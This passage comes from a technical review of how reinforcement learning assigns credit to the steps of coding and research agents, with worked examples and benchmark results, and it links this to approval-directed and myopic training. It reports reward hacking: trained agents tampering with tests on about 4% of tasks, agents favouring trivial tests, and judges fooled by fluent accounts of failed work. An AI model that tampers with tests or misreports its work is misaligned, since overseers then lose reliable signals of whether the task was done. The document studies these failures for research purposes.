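To use the other 96%, they had a language model, OpenAI's o3, check every segment for 24 features. Most are faults, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action three times. Some concern the user's reply, such as a complaint or a request to undo the work. o3 was not told whether the code survived. They then trained a much smaller critic, with 4 billion parameters, to read a segment and predict both its features and its success. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

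On benchmarks, the faults were associated with lower success, as expected. The success rate was 21 points lower when the agent left the implementation incomplete. In real use, the same fault made practically no difference, and several others were associated with slightly better outcomes. Segments in which the agent repeated a failed action or put files in the wrong place did about 6 points better than segments without these faults, and those with risky actions did 5 points better. However, outcomes were 13 points worse when the user asked to remove or undo work.

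Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker links to noisy measures of success and to conversations in which later work overwrites earlier work. Another possible explanation is that long, ambitious sessions contain both more mess and more code worth keeping. The list of faults was a poor guide to what users kept, even though any programmer would agree with it. Other rubrics written from common sense could have the same problem if no one checks them.

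A critic trained only on benchmark tasks predicted code survival slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.45. The best critic trained on real use reached 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable.

That critic was better at choosing between attempts on SWE-bench Verified. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, it gained 15.9 points over picking one of eight attempts at random. Over all 500 tasks, the success rate rose from 73.2% to 77.8%. Learning the 24 features clearly helped, since a critic trained only to predict survival gained about a third as much on the 148 tasks. It also did worse than chance at choosing between attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, although it worked on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

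Wang and colleagues suggest using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they didn't try it. They used the critic to choose 3,673 segments for another model to imitate, which reinforces every step in a chosen segment and none in the rest. The model's success rate rose from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks. It rose further, to 50.4%, when the same number of segments were chosen because their code had actually survived rather than because the critic predicted it would.

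### Grading a plan by whether it helps

A rubric can reward work that looks good but achieves nothing. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this by checking whether the work is useful to another model. In their method, TraceLift, one model writes a plan for solving a programming or mathematics problem, and a second model, the *executor*, reads the plan and produces the solution. Training changes only the planner.

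The reward has two halves:

reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × plan quality × uplift

Plan quality is a score from 0 to 1. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one, each estimated from three tries. Suppose the executor solves a problem one time in three without a plan and every time with a certain plan. If that plan's quality is 0.9, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.80. If another plan also scores 0.9 for quality but makes the executor fail every time, the reward is −0.15. Without the uplift factor, that harmful plan would have earned 0.45 from its quality score.

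Oddly, the multiplication means that a harmful plan earns a lower reward if it is better written. A clumsy plan with a quality of 0.2 that did the same harm would lose only 0.03. Perhaps penalizing the better plan more is reasonable, since a persuasive bad plan is more dangerous than an obviously bad one, but the researchers don't give this reason for the design.

The quality grader receives the problem and the plan, but not the executor's solution or the test result. It was trained on 6,000 problems, each with one sound piece of reasoning and several copies containing deliberate errors, such as a missed special case. A language model scored every version against a rubric, and the grader was trained to match those scores. The final reward applies to the whole plan rather than to individual lines of reasoning.

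With a 7-billion-parameter planner, training on test results alone gave an average of 52.3% on four coding benchmarks, while TraceLift reached 54.9%. When the researchers kept the rubric's quality score but removed the uplift factor, the average was 51.6%, slightly below tests alone. That difference is too small to show that the rubric did harm, because changing the number of executor tries from three to five moved the result by 1.7 points. But the rubric score improved on tests alone only when the researchers used the uplift factor to tie it to results.

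The uplift factor rewards whatever makes another model succeed, so it has the same weakness as the frozen-model test in MONA's loan experiment. A TraceLift planner could learn to pass the executor something that earns the reward for the wrong reason. The method relies on the quality score to prevent this, and the coding rubric includes a criterion against just handing over the finished code.

### Replaying a step without a judge

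Credit assignment is easier in software because a program can save the state of a project and return to it later. Li and colleagues return to saved states to find out what would have happened if the agent had done something else, without using a judge.

After an attempt, the program picks up to four steps at which the agent was unsure what to do, with a preference for steps that changed something. For each, it restores the project to the moment before the step, has the agent take a different action and lets it carry on to the end. The tests then give both versions a result of 1 or 0, and

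advantage of the chosen step = result of the real attempt − result of the replay

The other steps keep an ordinary advantage, the real result minus the group mean.

In the failed second attempt at the blank-date bug, ordinary training of this kind gives every step 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Suppose the program goes back to the search, the agent opens a different file, and this replay also fails. Finding the right file then gets 0 − 0 = 0, so training no longer discourages it. If the program next goes back to the edit and the agent writes a narrower one that passes the tests, the original bad edit gets 0 − 1 = −1. The method can produce a signal like this even when every attempt in the original group failed.

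However, a single replay is a noisy measurement. If the agent had opened the wrong file and then recovered by luck, finding the right file would have received −1. Such errors should average out over thousands of attempts, as they do in GRPO. Li and colleagues prove that the comparison is unbiased for a step fixed in advance, but the proof doesn't cover the steps they use, which they choose after seeing the whole attempt.

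Their agent resolved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 2.6 points more than their version of SWE-TRACE. The replays increased total GPU time from 188 hours to 321, but ordinary training for the same length of time reached only 36.7%. Combining replay with SWE-TRACE's rubric gave 44.9%, so the rubric contributed something the replays didn't.

Most of the benefit of the replays came from knowing which steps mattered, rather than from finding better attempts to learn from. The researchers tested this by giving another agent the same kind of replays but using them only to replace a failed attempt with a successful one. With equal computing time, that agent reached 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for the agent that used replays to assign credit to steps and 33.3% for the agent without replays.

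All this depends on restoring the project exactly and with few resources. In a smaller experiment with one run per setting, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared when replays took four times the resources. The researchers also had to remove the 7% to 9% of candidate tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results.

The result of a replay is only as reliable as the tests run at the end of it. On about 4% of tasks, the agent trained with this method tampered with the tests or the program that runs them instead of fixing the bug, almost as often as the agent with ordinary training. If tampering passes the tests and the honest alternative fails them, the method gives the tampering full credit.

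## Grading the steps of research and tool-using agents

Replaying a step works for software because tests can grade the new ending, but a research report has no test suite. An agent may search and read for fifteen turns before it writes anything a judge can mark, and the mark then depends heavily on the writing. A good search can therefore go unrewarded because the summary is bad.

Research steps are also fairly easy to grade one at a time, because most return text that a judge can compare with the question. The simplest to study are questions that take several searches but have a short, checkable answer.

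### Step scores that add up to the result

"In what year was the designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge born?" is a *multi-hop* question. The agent has to find the designer, Leon Moisseiff, before it can look up his birth year, 1872. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on three public sets of such questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The agent can search or give its final answer, and it can search at most three times (six on MuSiQue). Each search returns one passage from a small collection supplied with the question. The outcome is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

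A second model grades every action. It reads the question, the earlier actions and their results, and the action itself, but not its result. It writes three criteria for that action, such as whether the query names the right person, and scores the action on each from −1 to +1. The step's score is the average of the three.

During reinforcement learning, nobody tells this grader what any single step deserves. Its training pushes the scores in each trajectory to add up to the outcome, by reducing

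(sum of the step scores − outcome)²

A penalty keeps the criteria close to their original wording. Without it, the grader could turn them into gibberish that produces convenient scores. The agent and the grader learn from the same attempts, so the grader can adapt as the agent's mistakes change.

The grader is first trained to imitate GPT-5.4, which wrote criteria and scores for complete trajectories. GPT-5.4 was given the final reward, and its scores had to add up to exactly that number. If three sensible searches ended in a wrong answer, GPT-5.4 had to offset any credit for them with negative scores somewhere in the same trajectory.

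The agent trains only on the outcome for the first few passes through the data and then on the step scores. Each action's credit is its return-to-go minus the average return-to-go of actions at the same position in other attempts. The table shows this calculation for one attempt at the question about the bridge's designer, with invented scores and averages.

| Action | Step score | Return-to-go | Average at this position | Advantage |
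|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the bridge's designer | +0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Search for the cause of the collapse | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Search for Moisseiff's date of birth | +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Answer "1872" | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Training still reinforces the second search, even though it was unnecessary and got a bad grade, because its return-to-go includes the later steps' scores. The bad grade doesn't reduce its credit, because the four scores have to add up to 1 and a lower score for the second search means a higher score for another step. If the grader had given +0.2 to the second search and 0 to the third, the second search's return-to-go would still be 0.7, while the third's would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

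This holds whenever the scores add up exactly, since then

return-to-go of a step = outcome − sum of the scores of earlier steps

The first search always gets the whole outcome, as it would under an outcome reward. For later actions, the earlier scores act as a baseline that estimates how well the attempt was already going, and training reinforces an action if the attempt ends better than that estimate. In practice, the scores add up only roughly because the grader doesn't have the reference answer, so a step's own score somewhat affects its credit.

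### What the step scores added

Tian and colleagues compared ARCO with Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, which reward only an exact match. They also compared it with three methods in which a frozen judge applies a rubric to the whole trajectory, including those from *Rubrics as Rewards* and *DR Tulu*.

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the rival methods that scores single steps. Its grader takes the history and an action and predicts the chance that the agent will eventually succeed. The training targets are estimates worked back from the final results of the agent's own attempts. The grader is also trained to capture how that chance changes from one action to the next. If the chance is 0.4 after one action and 0.7 after the next, the second action made 0.3 of progress. Unlike ARCO's grader, it gives only a number, without criteria.

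The table shows the percentage of exact matches on 500 questions from each dataset for agents built on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. For the methods that reward exact matches and those that apply a rubric to the whole trajectory, the table gives each group's best result in each setting.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Exact match only | Rubric for the whole trajectory | AgentPRM | ARCO |
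|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 34.4 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 18.4 | 35.0 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 36.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen | 47.8 | 63.4 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama | 26.0 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 59.6 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | 19.4 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| MuSiQue, Llama | 9.4 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 |

ARCO came first in all six settings, and that consistency is better evidence for it than the size of its lead. It beat exact-match training by only 1.4 to 2.8 points, or 7 to 14 questions out of 500. Tian and colleagues also report each method's score from the point in training where it did best on those same questions, which slightly inflates every score.

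Step scores alone clearly weren't enough, since AgentPRM did worse than exact-match training every time. In their own experiments, Xi and colleagues mainly used AgentPRM to choose between candidate actions while the agent was working, and it did this very well. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 3-billion-parameter agent scored 76.0 with AgentPRM and 57.0 with a model trained to predict only final results. As with the judges of coding agents, success at choosing between candidates didn't carry over to training, although the tasks differed and the training comparison comes from a competing team.

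ARCO's criteria helped. On HotpotQA with the Qwen model, scoring steps without writing any criteria got 39.8 and using the same three criteria for every step got 38.0, both below the 41.0 from exact-match training. Hiding the earlier steps from the grader lowered scores surprisingly little, by at most 1.8 points in any setting. None of these tests kept ARCO's grader frozen, so they don't show how much of its lead over AgentPRM came from updating the grader during training.

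The scores were least informative for searches, where credit is hardest to assign. Tian and colleagues took random pairs of one correct and one wrong trajectory and checked how often the correct one had the higher score. It did 82% to 87% of the time for the final answer, but only 58% to 65% of the time for searches, when guessing would give 50%. They attribute this to the training target, which sets the total score but not how to divide it among the steps. The grader also scores a search before receiving its results, and a sensible search can easily precede a wrong answer, so even a perfect judgment of whether a search was sensible would not fully predict whether the answer was correct.

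### Crediting pages for new evidence

Most research questions have no reference answer for the scores to add up to. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the rubric for the final report to assess how much each web page helps the agent meet each criterion.

The agent can search, which returns links with short snippets, or open a page and read it. When it opens a page, an AI judge scores the page separately for each criterion. The judge reads the question, the criterion with some reference evidence for it, the agent's reasoning before opening the page, and the page's content. It also gets a list of the relevant findings from earlier pages. A page earns 0 if it adds nothing new for the criterion, 0.2 if it adds a partial clue, and 0.5 if it adds strong new evidence. The program sums these scores, up to a maximum of 1, and adds the new findings to the list.

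A search gets the credit of any pages from its results that the agent opens later, plus 0.1 for each criterion that a snippet from an unopened result supports. The total is again limited to 1.

The program then normalizes the credits across all the research turns in the group of attempts and adds the result to the ordinary advantage from the final report:

advantage of a research turn = outcome advantage + normalized credit of that turn

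The report itself gets only the outcome advantage. The judge is an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It follows written instructions and was not specially trained to predict the final mark.

In the invented attempt below, the agent does decent research on the Tacoma Narrows collapse, but its report wrongly blames gusts of wind, so the attempt gets an outcome advantage of −1. The average credit in the group is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

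| Turn | New evidence | Credit | Normalized credit | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the collapse | leads to pages A and B | 0.7 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Open page A | flutter (0.5), part of the deck's role (0.2) | 0.7 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Open page B | none, explains flutter again | 0 | −1.33 | −2.33 |
| Search for later bridge designs | leads to page C | 0.5 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| Open page C | wind-tunnel tests of later bridges (0.5) | 0.5 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
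| Write the report | not applicable | none | none | −1.00 |

An outcome reward would have given every turn −1. Here the bad report does not count against the first search or page A, but it still counts against the search for later designs, which was also useful.

Page B fares worst, even though opening a second source can be a sensible way to check the first. Under the judge's instructions, a page that confirms a known fact earns nothing unless it is a materially stronger source, which can earn some credit. The trained agent seems to have learned this. It opened pages 365 times on 128 test questions, compared with 668 times for an agent trained on outcomes alone. Reading less is efficient if the extra pages were redundant, but it could be a bad habit on questions where sources disagree.

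### Dr.Credit against outcome training

Zhu and colleagues compared two agents that differed only in the credit they received for research turns. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had first been trained to imitate 1,505 research trajectories. Both then trained for 200 rounds on the same 7,149 questions with the same outcome reward, mostly a rubric score for the report.

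Averaged over four benchmarks, the starting model scored 52.4, the agent trained on outcomes alone scored 58.2, and Dr.Credit scored 61.7. Outcome training therefore added 5.8 points, and the turn credit added another 3.5. Kimi K3, the best of the large models tested with the same tools, averaged 63.6.

One of the four benchmarks consists of held-out questions from the training data. On the other three, which used different models as judges, the turn credit still added 2.9 to 4.4 points. It therefore did more than teach the agent to score well with one judge, although all four benchmarks rely on AI judges of some kind.

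Most of the benefit depended on the list of established points. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on three of the benchmarks, removing the turn credit lowered the average by 3.5 points, and keeping the credit but judging each page without the list lowered it by 3.0. Without the list, an agent can earn full credit each time it finds the same fact, so it has little incentive to look for new ones. Training the research turns on turn credit alone, without the outcome advantage, lowered the average by 2.3 points.

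The researchers also tried passing each turn's credit back to earlier turns with a discount factor of 0.95, similar to the return-to-go in ARCO. This lowered the four-benchmark average from 61.7 to 59.9. One likely reason is that a search already inherits credit from the pages it leads to, so passing credit back again counts the same page twice.

As Dr.Credit's agent trained, its average attempt fell from 13.2 turns to 7.8. When both agents were limited to a fixed number of turns, Dr.Credit's reports scored 67.7 with eight turns, while the other agent's best score at any limit was 66.4, with twelve. The shorter attempts also cut training time from 75 hours to 64. But the judge made about 29 assessments per attempt, partly on separate machines, so total computing may not have fallen.

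### Rules written once, before training

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to have a language model write the criteria as rules that an ordinary program can check. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for ALFWorld (a text game of household chores), WebShop, and question answering with a search tool. GPT-5.6 wrote fifteen yes-or-no rules for each environment before training began, and no model judges anything after that.

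Five of the rules detect useful new information, such as the location of an object the task requires. Five detect progress on the task, such as picking that object up. The last five detect invalid actions, such as a command the game rejects. A program fills in the details for each task, so the same rule checks for an apple in one game and a mug in another.

The rules take as input the situation before an action, the action itself, and the environment's immediate response, but not the final result or, in question answering, the reference answer. They are fixed, so they aren't trained to match any target.

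The main motivation was that attempts rarely succeeded. Of the attempts sampled from a small untrained model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no successful attempt. A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Yet human annotators and an AI judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts contained some useful signal, such as a valid command or a little measurable progress.

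A simple reward for each satisfied rule would let the agent collect credit by looking at the same apple again and again. TRCA therefore splits the reward:

step reward = 0.2 × reward for every rule satisfied + 0.8 × reward for rules satisfied for the first time

Seeing the apple again earns a fifth of the reward for seeing it the first time. Only the first part of the reward penalizes invalid actions. The smaller part, for repeats, still seems useful, because rewarding only first occurrences reduced the small model's success rate on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%.

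Each action gets credit for its own step reward, later step rewards and the final result, with a discount factor of 0.95. The program compares this total with the totals for actions taken in similar situations, then adds the usual advantage for the whole attempt. Earlier actions therefore get credit for later rule-based rewards, as they did in the version of Dr.Credit that performed worse. Zhang and colleagues used the same discount throughout, so they didn't test whether passing credit back to earlier actions helps here.

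With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA completed 94.5% of the ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 83.3% and 75.0% for GRPO with outcome rewards. GiGPO, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison because it also compares actions taken in similar situations, but without rules. It completed 90.8% and 72.8%. GraphGPO, which derives step credit from the routes that led to success, came closest to TRCA, with 93.3% and 80.3%. The gap between the two on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs.

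On seven question-answering datasets, a model of the same size averaged 48.4% with TRCA and 47.2% with GiGPO. The smaller gain is unsurprising because a program can read the state of a shopping site or a text game, but a fixed rule can only crudely check whether a passage supports an answer. Open-ended research would be even harder to check this way.

### Dividing one verdict among the steps

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the AI judge but has it mark each attempt only once, after the agent has finished. The team, from IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a method for tasks where no program can check success. They trained on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday digital chores, without using its tests.

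The judge is GPT-5.4, with no further training to match outcomes or human grades. For each task it drafts criteria from the instructions, adds more after reading each of the agent's six attempts, and merges them into one rubric. For a task about accepting payment requests from coworkers, one criterion was that the agent approved all the eligible requests and no others. The judge then reads each finished trajectory, marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and names the steps responsible. The program drops any criterion that no attempt failed. An attempt's reward is

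(criteria passed − criteria failed) / (criteria passed + criteria failed)

GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages as usual. DRACO then divides each attempt's advantage among its steps by a fixed formula. A step's *quality* is the fraction of passes among the criteria that name it, and a step that no criterion names gets the average quality of the others. In an attempt with a positive advantage, a step's weight is its quality. In an attempt with a negative advantage, its weight is 1 minus its quality, so the worst steps get most of the blame. For each token in a step,

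advantage = attempt's advantage × (tokens in all steps × step's weight) / (tokens in this step × sum of the weights)

Dividing by the step's length stops a step from gaining influence just because it is long. The total over the tokens stays the same as in ordinary GRPO.

The failed second attempt at the blank-date bug shows the effect. Suppose its advantage is −1 and its four steps are equally long. The step qualities used here are invented.

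| Step | Quality | Weight | Advantage with DRACO | Advantage with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Find the file | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Edit the function | 0 | 1 | −2.67 | −1 |
| Run the tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.33 | −1 |

With DRACO, the bad edit no longer discourages the agent from finding the file, but the agent isn't encouraged to find it either. DRACO never changes the sign of an attempt's advantage, so a good step in a below-average attempt gets 0 at best. In Dr.Credit, an excellent search can get a positive advantage even if the report is bad.

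Whether training reinforces or discourages an attempt depends on how it compares with the rest of its group, not on whether it succeeded. In one real example from Gandhi and colleagues, an attempt failed three of its five criteria, for a reward of −0.2, but training still reinforced it because the other attempts had done worse on average. The two steps with perfect quality got three times the weight of the two worst.

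### DRACO on AppWorld and Tau-Bench

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's two test sets. The harder set includes unfamiliar apps. The last column gives results for the banking tasks in Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark that none of the agents had trained on.

| Training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | Tau-Bench, banking |
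|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Test results only | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, divided among steps | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New rubrics for each task | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| DRACO (new rubrics, divided among steps) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO with the agent as its own judge | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

DRACO used no test results in training, yet it beat the agent trained on them by 5.3 points on the normal AppWorld tasks, 1.6 on the harder AppWorld tasks, and 2.8 on Tau-Bench. Training on random rewards raised the score on the normal tasks from 69.4 to 74.0, so part of each trained agent's improvement may have little to do with what the reward measured.

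These results are weaker evidence against outcome rewards than they seem, because every agent made only six attempts per task on 90 training tasks, and outcome rewards work much better with more attempts. With an older and weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO reached 62.9% on the normal tasks, compared with 66.2% for SALT, a method that uses the test results and divides the credit among steps. Gandhi and colleagues trained each version only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

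Dividing the verdict among the steps added 3.2 points on the normal tasks when the rubrics were new for each task, but only 0.8 with a fixed rubric. Most of the difference comes from how the formula treats an attempt that passes every criterion: all its steps have the same quality, so they get equal credit. This happened increasingly often with the fixed rubric as the agent improved. By the last quarter of training, the step qualities made no difference in about 92% of attempts. With new rubrics the figure was 57%, so even DRACO often spreads the credit evenly.

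Using the agent as its own judge cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316. On the normal tasks, the agent trained this way did about as well as one trained on test results, and it did slightly better elsewhere. In a separate check of a simpler version of this self-judge, the agent gave a pass to 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had marked as failed, and it became more lenient during training.

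Gandhi and colleagues measured whether the agent improved, but not whether the judge blamed the right steps. They point out that an agent can improve even when the wrong steps get credit. The typical step is linked to only one criterion, so one wrong verdict can change its quality from 1 to 0.

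## Approval or a denser outcome reward: how to tell them apart

When an AI judge grades an agent's steps, training makes the actions the judge approves of more likely. The agent can therefore look like the approval-directed agents Christiano proposed in 2014, even if it isn't one.

This argument needs three premises:

1. The judge rates each action before anyone knows its consequences.
2. Training reinforces each action only by its own rating.
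3. Nobody has fitted the judge's standard to final success.

The first two premises match the first two conditions implied by Christiano's posts. The third is needed because a judge can rate an action beforehand and still only be predicting the final reward. If any premise fails, the grades may just be the outcome reward spread over more steps. The premises are necessary for approval-direction but not sufficient, because the judge could still be ignorant or easy to fool even if all three hold.

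### One choice, trained three ways

Suppose an agent writes tests, then writes a program and has to run it against those tests. An AI judge gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, because the trivial tests are correct but cover very little. The program later scores 0.5 if the agent wrote thorough tests and 1.0 if it wrote trivial ones. These numbers are invented.

| What the test-writing step gets credit for | Thorough tests | Trivial tests | The agent learns to write |
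|---|---|---|---|
| Its own grade | 0.9 | 0.8 | thorough tests |
| Its own grade plus the program's later score | 1.4 | 1.8 | trivial tests |
| Its own grade, from a judge that has learned to predict that sum | 1.4 | 1.8 | trivial tests |

In the second row, the judge still scores thorough tests 0.1 higher than trivial ones, but the later score is 0.5 higher for trivial tests, which outweighs the judge's 0.1. This violates the second premise. A developer who read the judge's comments would find nothing wrong with them.

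The first two premises still hold in the third row: the judge gives its grade before the program exists, and the step gets no credit for anything else. But this judge has learned from past attempts that trivial tests lead to high totals, so even myopic training now favours them.

### Ratings given after the fact

The first premise does not hold for most judges of coding agents. The graders in SWE-TRACE and SWE-RM read the finished trajectory, although Han and colleagues call theirs a process reward model.

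A rubric's wording isn't enough to distinguish approval from a denser outcome reward either. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents with a rubric-based judge that gives a quarter of the marks for purposeful steps that bring a solution closer, and another quarter for strategy, such as forming hypotheses and ruling out dead ends. A thoughtful overseer would look for the same things before approving an action. But this judge applies the criteria to a whole trajectory, so its scores can depend on which steps turned out to be detours.

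DRACO's judge also works with hindsight. Gandhi and colleagues instruct it to find specific moments in the trajectory as evidence for each criterion, and to fail the agent on a criterion if it finds no evidence that the agent met it. They do prevent undeserved credit in one case, by telling the judge to mark a criterion about error recovery as not applicable instead of passed if no error occurred.

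Rating each action separately can lose its benefit if the judge first watches the whole trajectory. Richard Ngo discusses this problem in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, where he calls this kind of rating "semi-myopia". If a series of actions misleads the supervisor into admiring the final state, the supervisor will think better of every action that led there, and training will reinforce them all, just as it would with return-to-go. In the example above, a judge that has watched the program pass every trivial test might raise its grade for those tests from 0.8 to 0.95, which is enough to change what the agent learns.

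ARCO does meet this premise, since its grader never sees the result of the action it is scoring. Dr.Credit and TRCA are harder to classify because they grade an action after seeing the environment's immediate response. Shah, one of MONA's inventors, considers that mostly safe. But Dr.Credit also credits a search for pages the agent opens later, so the search's grade depends on more than the immediate response.

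SWE-TRACE is closer to the 2014 proposal at run time than in training. At run time, the agent takes whichever proposed action its grader scores highest. This is almost exactly Arthur's rule, except that the grader learned to score actions partly from which trajectories had passed the tests.

### Credit from later steps

The second premise almost never holds. ARCO and TRCA pass later rewards back to earlier actions. Dr.Credit adds the final report's advantage to every research turn, and DRACO divides up a verdict on the whole attempt. TraceLift is an exception only because it trains a single step, the plan, and the reward for the plan depends on what another model achieves with it.

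It is even possible to reward every step without anyone approving of anything. The coding agent that Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, describe has no judge. Each time the agent changes the project, a second copy of the project repeats the change and runs the tests while the agent carries on working. On average, this adds only about two seconds of waiting. The reward for a step is the change it causes in a progress score:

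progress = 0.05 × share of relevant files found + 0.2 × (share of failing tests fixed − penalty for breaking others)

A relevant file counts as 0.2 if its name appears in search results and as 1 once the agent has read it. If the agent breaks any tests that used to pass, the penalty is 0.1 plus half the fraction of those tests that it broke. Each step also gets the outcome advantage of the whole attempt, plus a fifth of the later changes in progress, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

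Suppose that fixing the blank-date bug means one test has to start passing and 100 others have to keep passing. The edit in the failed second attempt fixes the first test but breaks the one on garbled dates, so it raises progress by 0.2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.005), or about 0.18. Cui and colleagues compute the outcome advantage by subtracting the average outcome of the *other* three attempts, two of which passed, so it is 0 − 2/3, or −0.67.

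| Step | Change in progress | Including its share of later changes | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | 0 | 0.04 | −0.63 |
| Find and open the file | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.58 |
| Edit the function | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.49 |
| Run the tests | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |

The edit that ruined the attempt gets the highest step reward of the four, because it fixed the target test and broke only one of a hundred others. A programmer who read it would probably have rated it the worst. The step rewards accurately reflect the test results and don't include anyone's opinion of the edit.

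### Judges fitted to success

Several graders violate the third premise by design. SWE-RM's judge learned to predict test results, ARCO's grader learns to give scores that add up to the outcome, and SWE-TRACE's grader learned partly from pairs of trajectories in which one had passed and the other had failed.

A rubric can also be fitted to outcomes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves the judge's weights unchanged and revises the text of its rubric, using a small set of trajectories with known outcomes. The criteria are there because they helped predict success, although anyone inspecting the judge would see an untrained model applying criteria in plain English.

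That method has a good purpose, to evaluate agents when no program can check the result. AI judges tend to accept an agent's fluent account of failed work, and comparing their verdicts with true outcomes may make them less likely to do so. The third premise therefore has a drawback, since a judge with no exposure to outcomes may be easier to deceive. But fitting a judge to outcomes may teach it to endorse whatever scores well.

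The third premise can't require overseers to know nothing about results, because that would rule out anyone with experience. Programmers value thorough tests partly because they have seen software fail its users without them. If a grader is instead fitted to the agent's own training reward, its only evidence is that trivial tests are rewarded. The two kinds of evidence should lead to the same grades if the reward is accurate, so the premise matters when the reward is wrong.

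All published methods also involve a milder kind of fitting, because developers try different judges and keep the ones that raise benchmark scores. This still selects judges for success, though it gives them much less information about the reward than training on thousands of outcomes does.

### What "only denser" means

A reward is denser if more of the steps carry some of it. It is *only* denser if the added rewards don't change which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to guarantee this in 1999, called *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it looks, and adds this to the reward for each step:

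F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the state before the action, *s*′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and loses by moving to a less promising one. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change that.

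Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, equals the judge's grade for the tests once the agent has written them, and returns to 0 at the end. The only other reward is the program's score, and there is no discounting.

| Tests | Reward for writing the tests | Reward for writing the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 1.0 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1.0 |

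The totals equal the program's scores, so the judge's preference has no effect on them. Even if the judge had given the thorough tests a million points, the next step would have subtracted them. The judge can affect how quickly the agent learns, but not which behaviour earns the most. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds however inaccurate the potential is, and even if it changes during training.

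All this depends on adding up the rewards across steps. If the first step were credited only with its own reward, the agent would compare 0.9 with 0.8 and write thorough tests. The shaping reward for that step is also very similar to MONA's approval reward, since both estimate how much an action has improved the agent's prospects. So, depending on the credit rule, the same judge's grades can either determine which tests the agent writes or have no influence on which tests are best.

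SWE-MILE's step rewards are based on this idea but don't have the full guarantee. The final potential isn't zero, so an agent that stops after fixing half the failing tests keeps 0.1 of credit for them. As with other potential-based rewards, though, an agent can't gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing a feature.

A more general condition covers step rewards of any form. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, consider every point an agent could reach, described by its history *h*. They compare two sets of actions. One contains the actions with the highest expected total of step rewards from that point on, assuming the best possible play afterwards. The other contains the actions with the best expected outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

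best actions by step rewards at *h* ⊆ best actions by outcome at *h*, for every *h*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Individual grades can be badly wrong as long as the totals still put the right action first. In the example, trivial tests score 0.5 higher on the outcome, so the judge could grade thorough tests higher by anything less than 0.5 without breaking the condition. Under myopic training, a difference of 0.1 is enough to break it.

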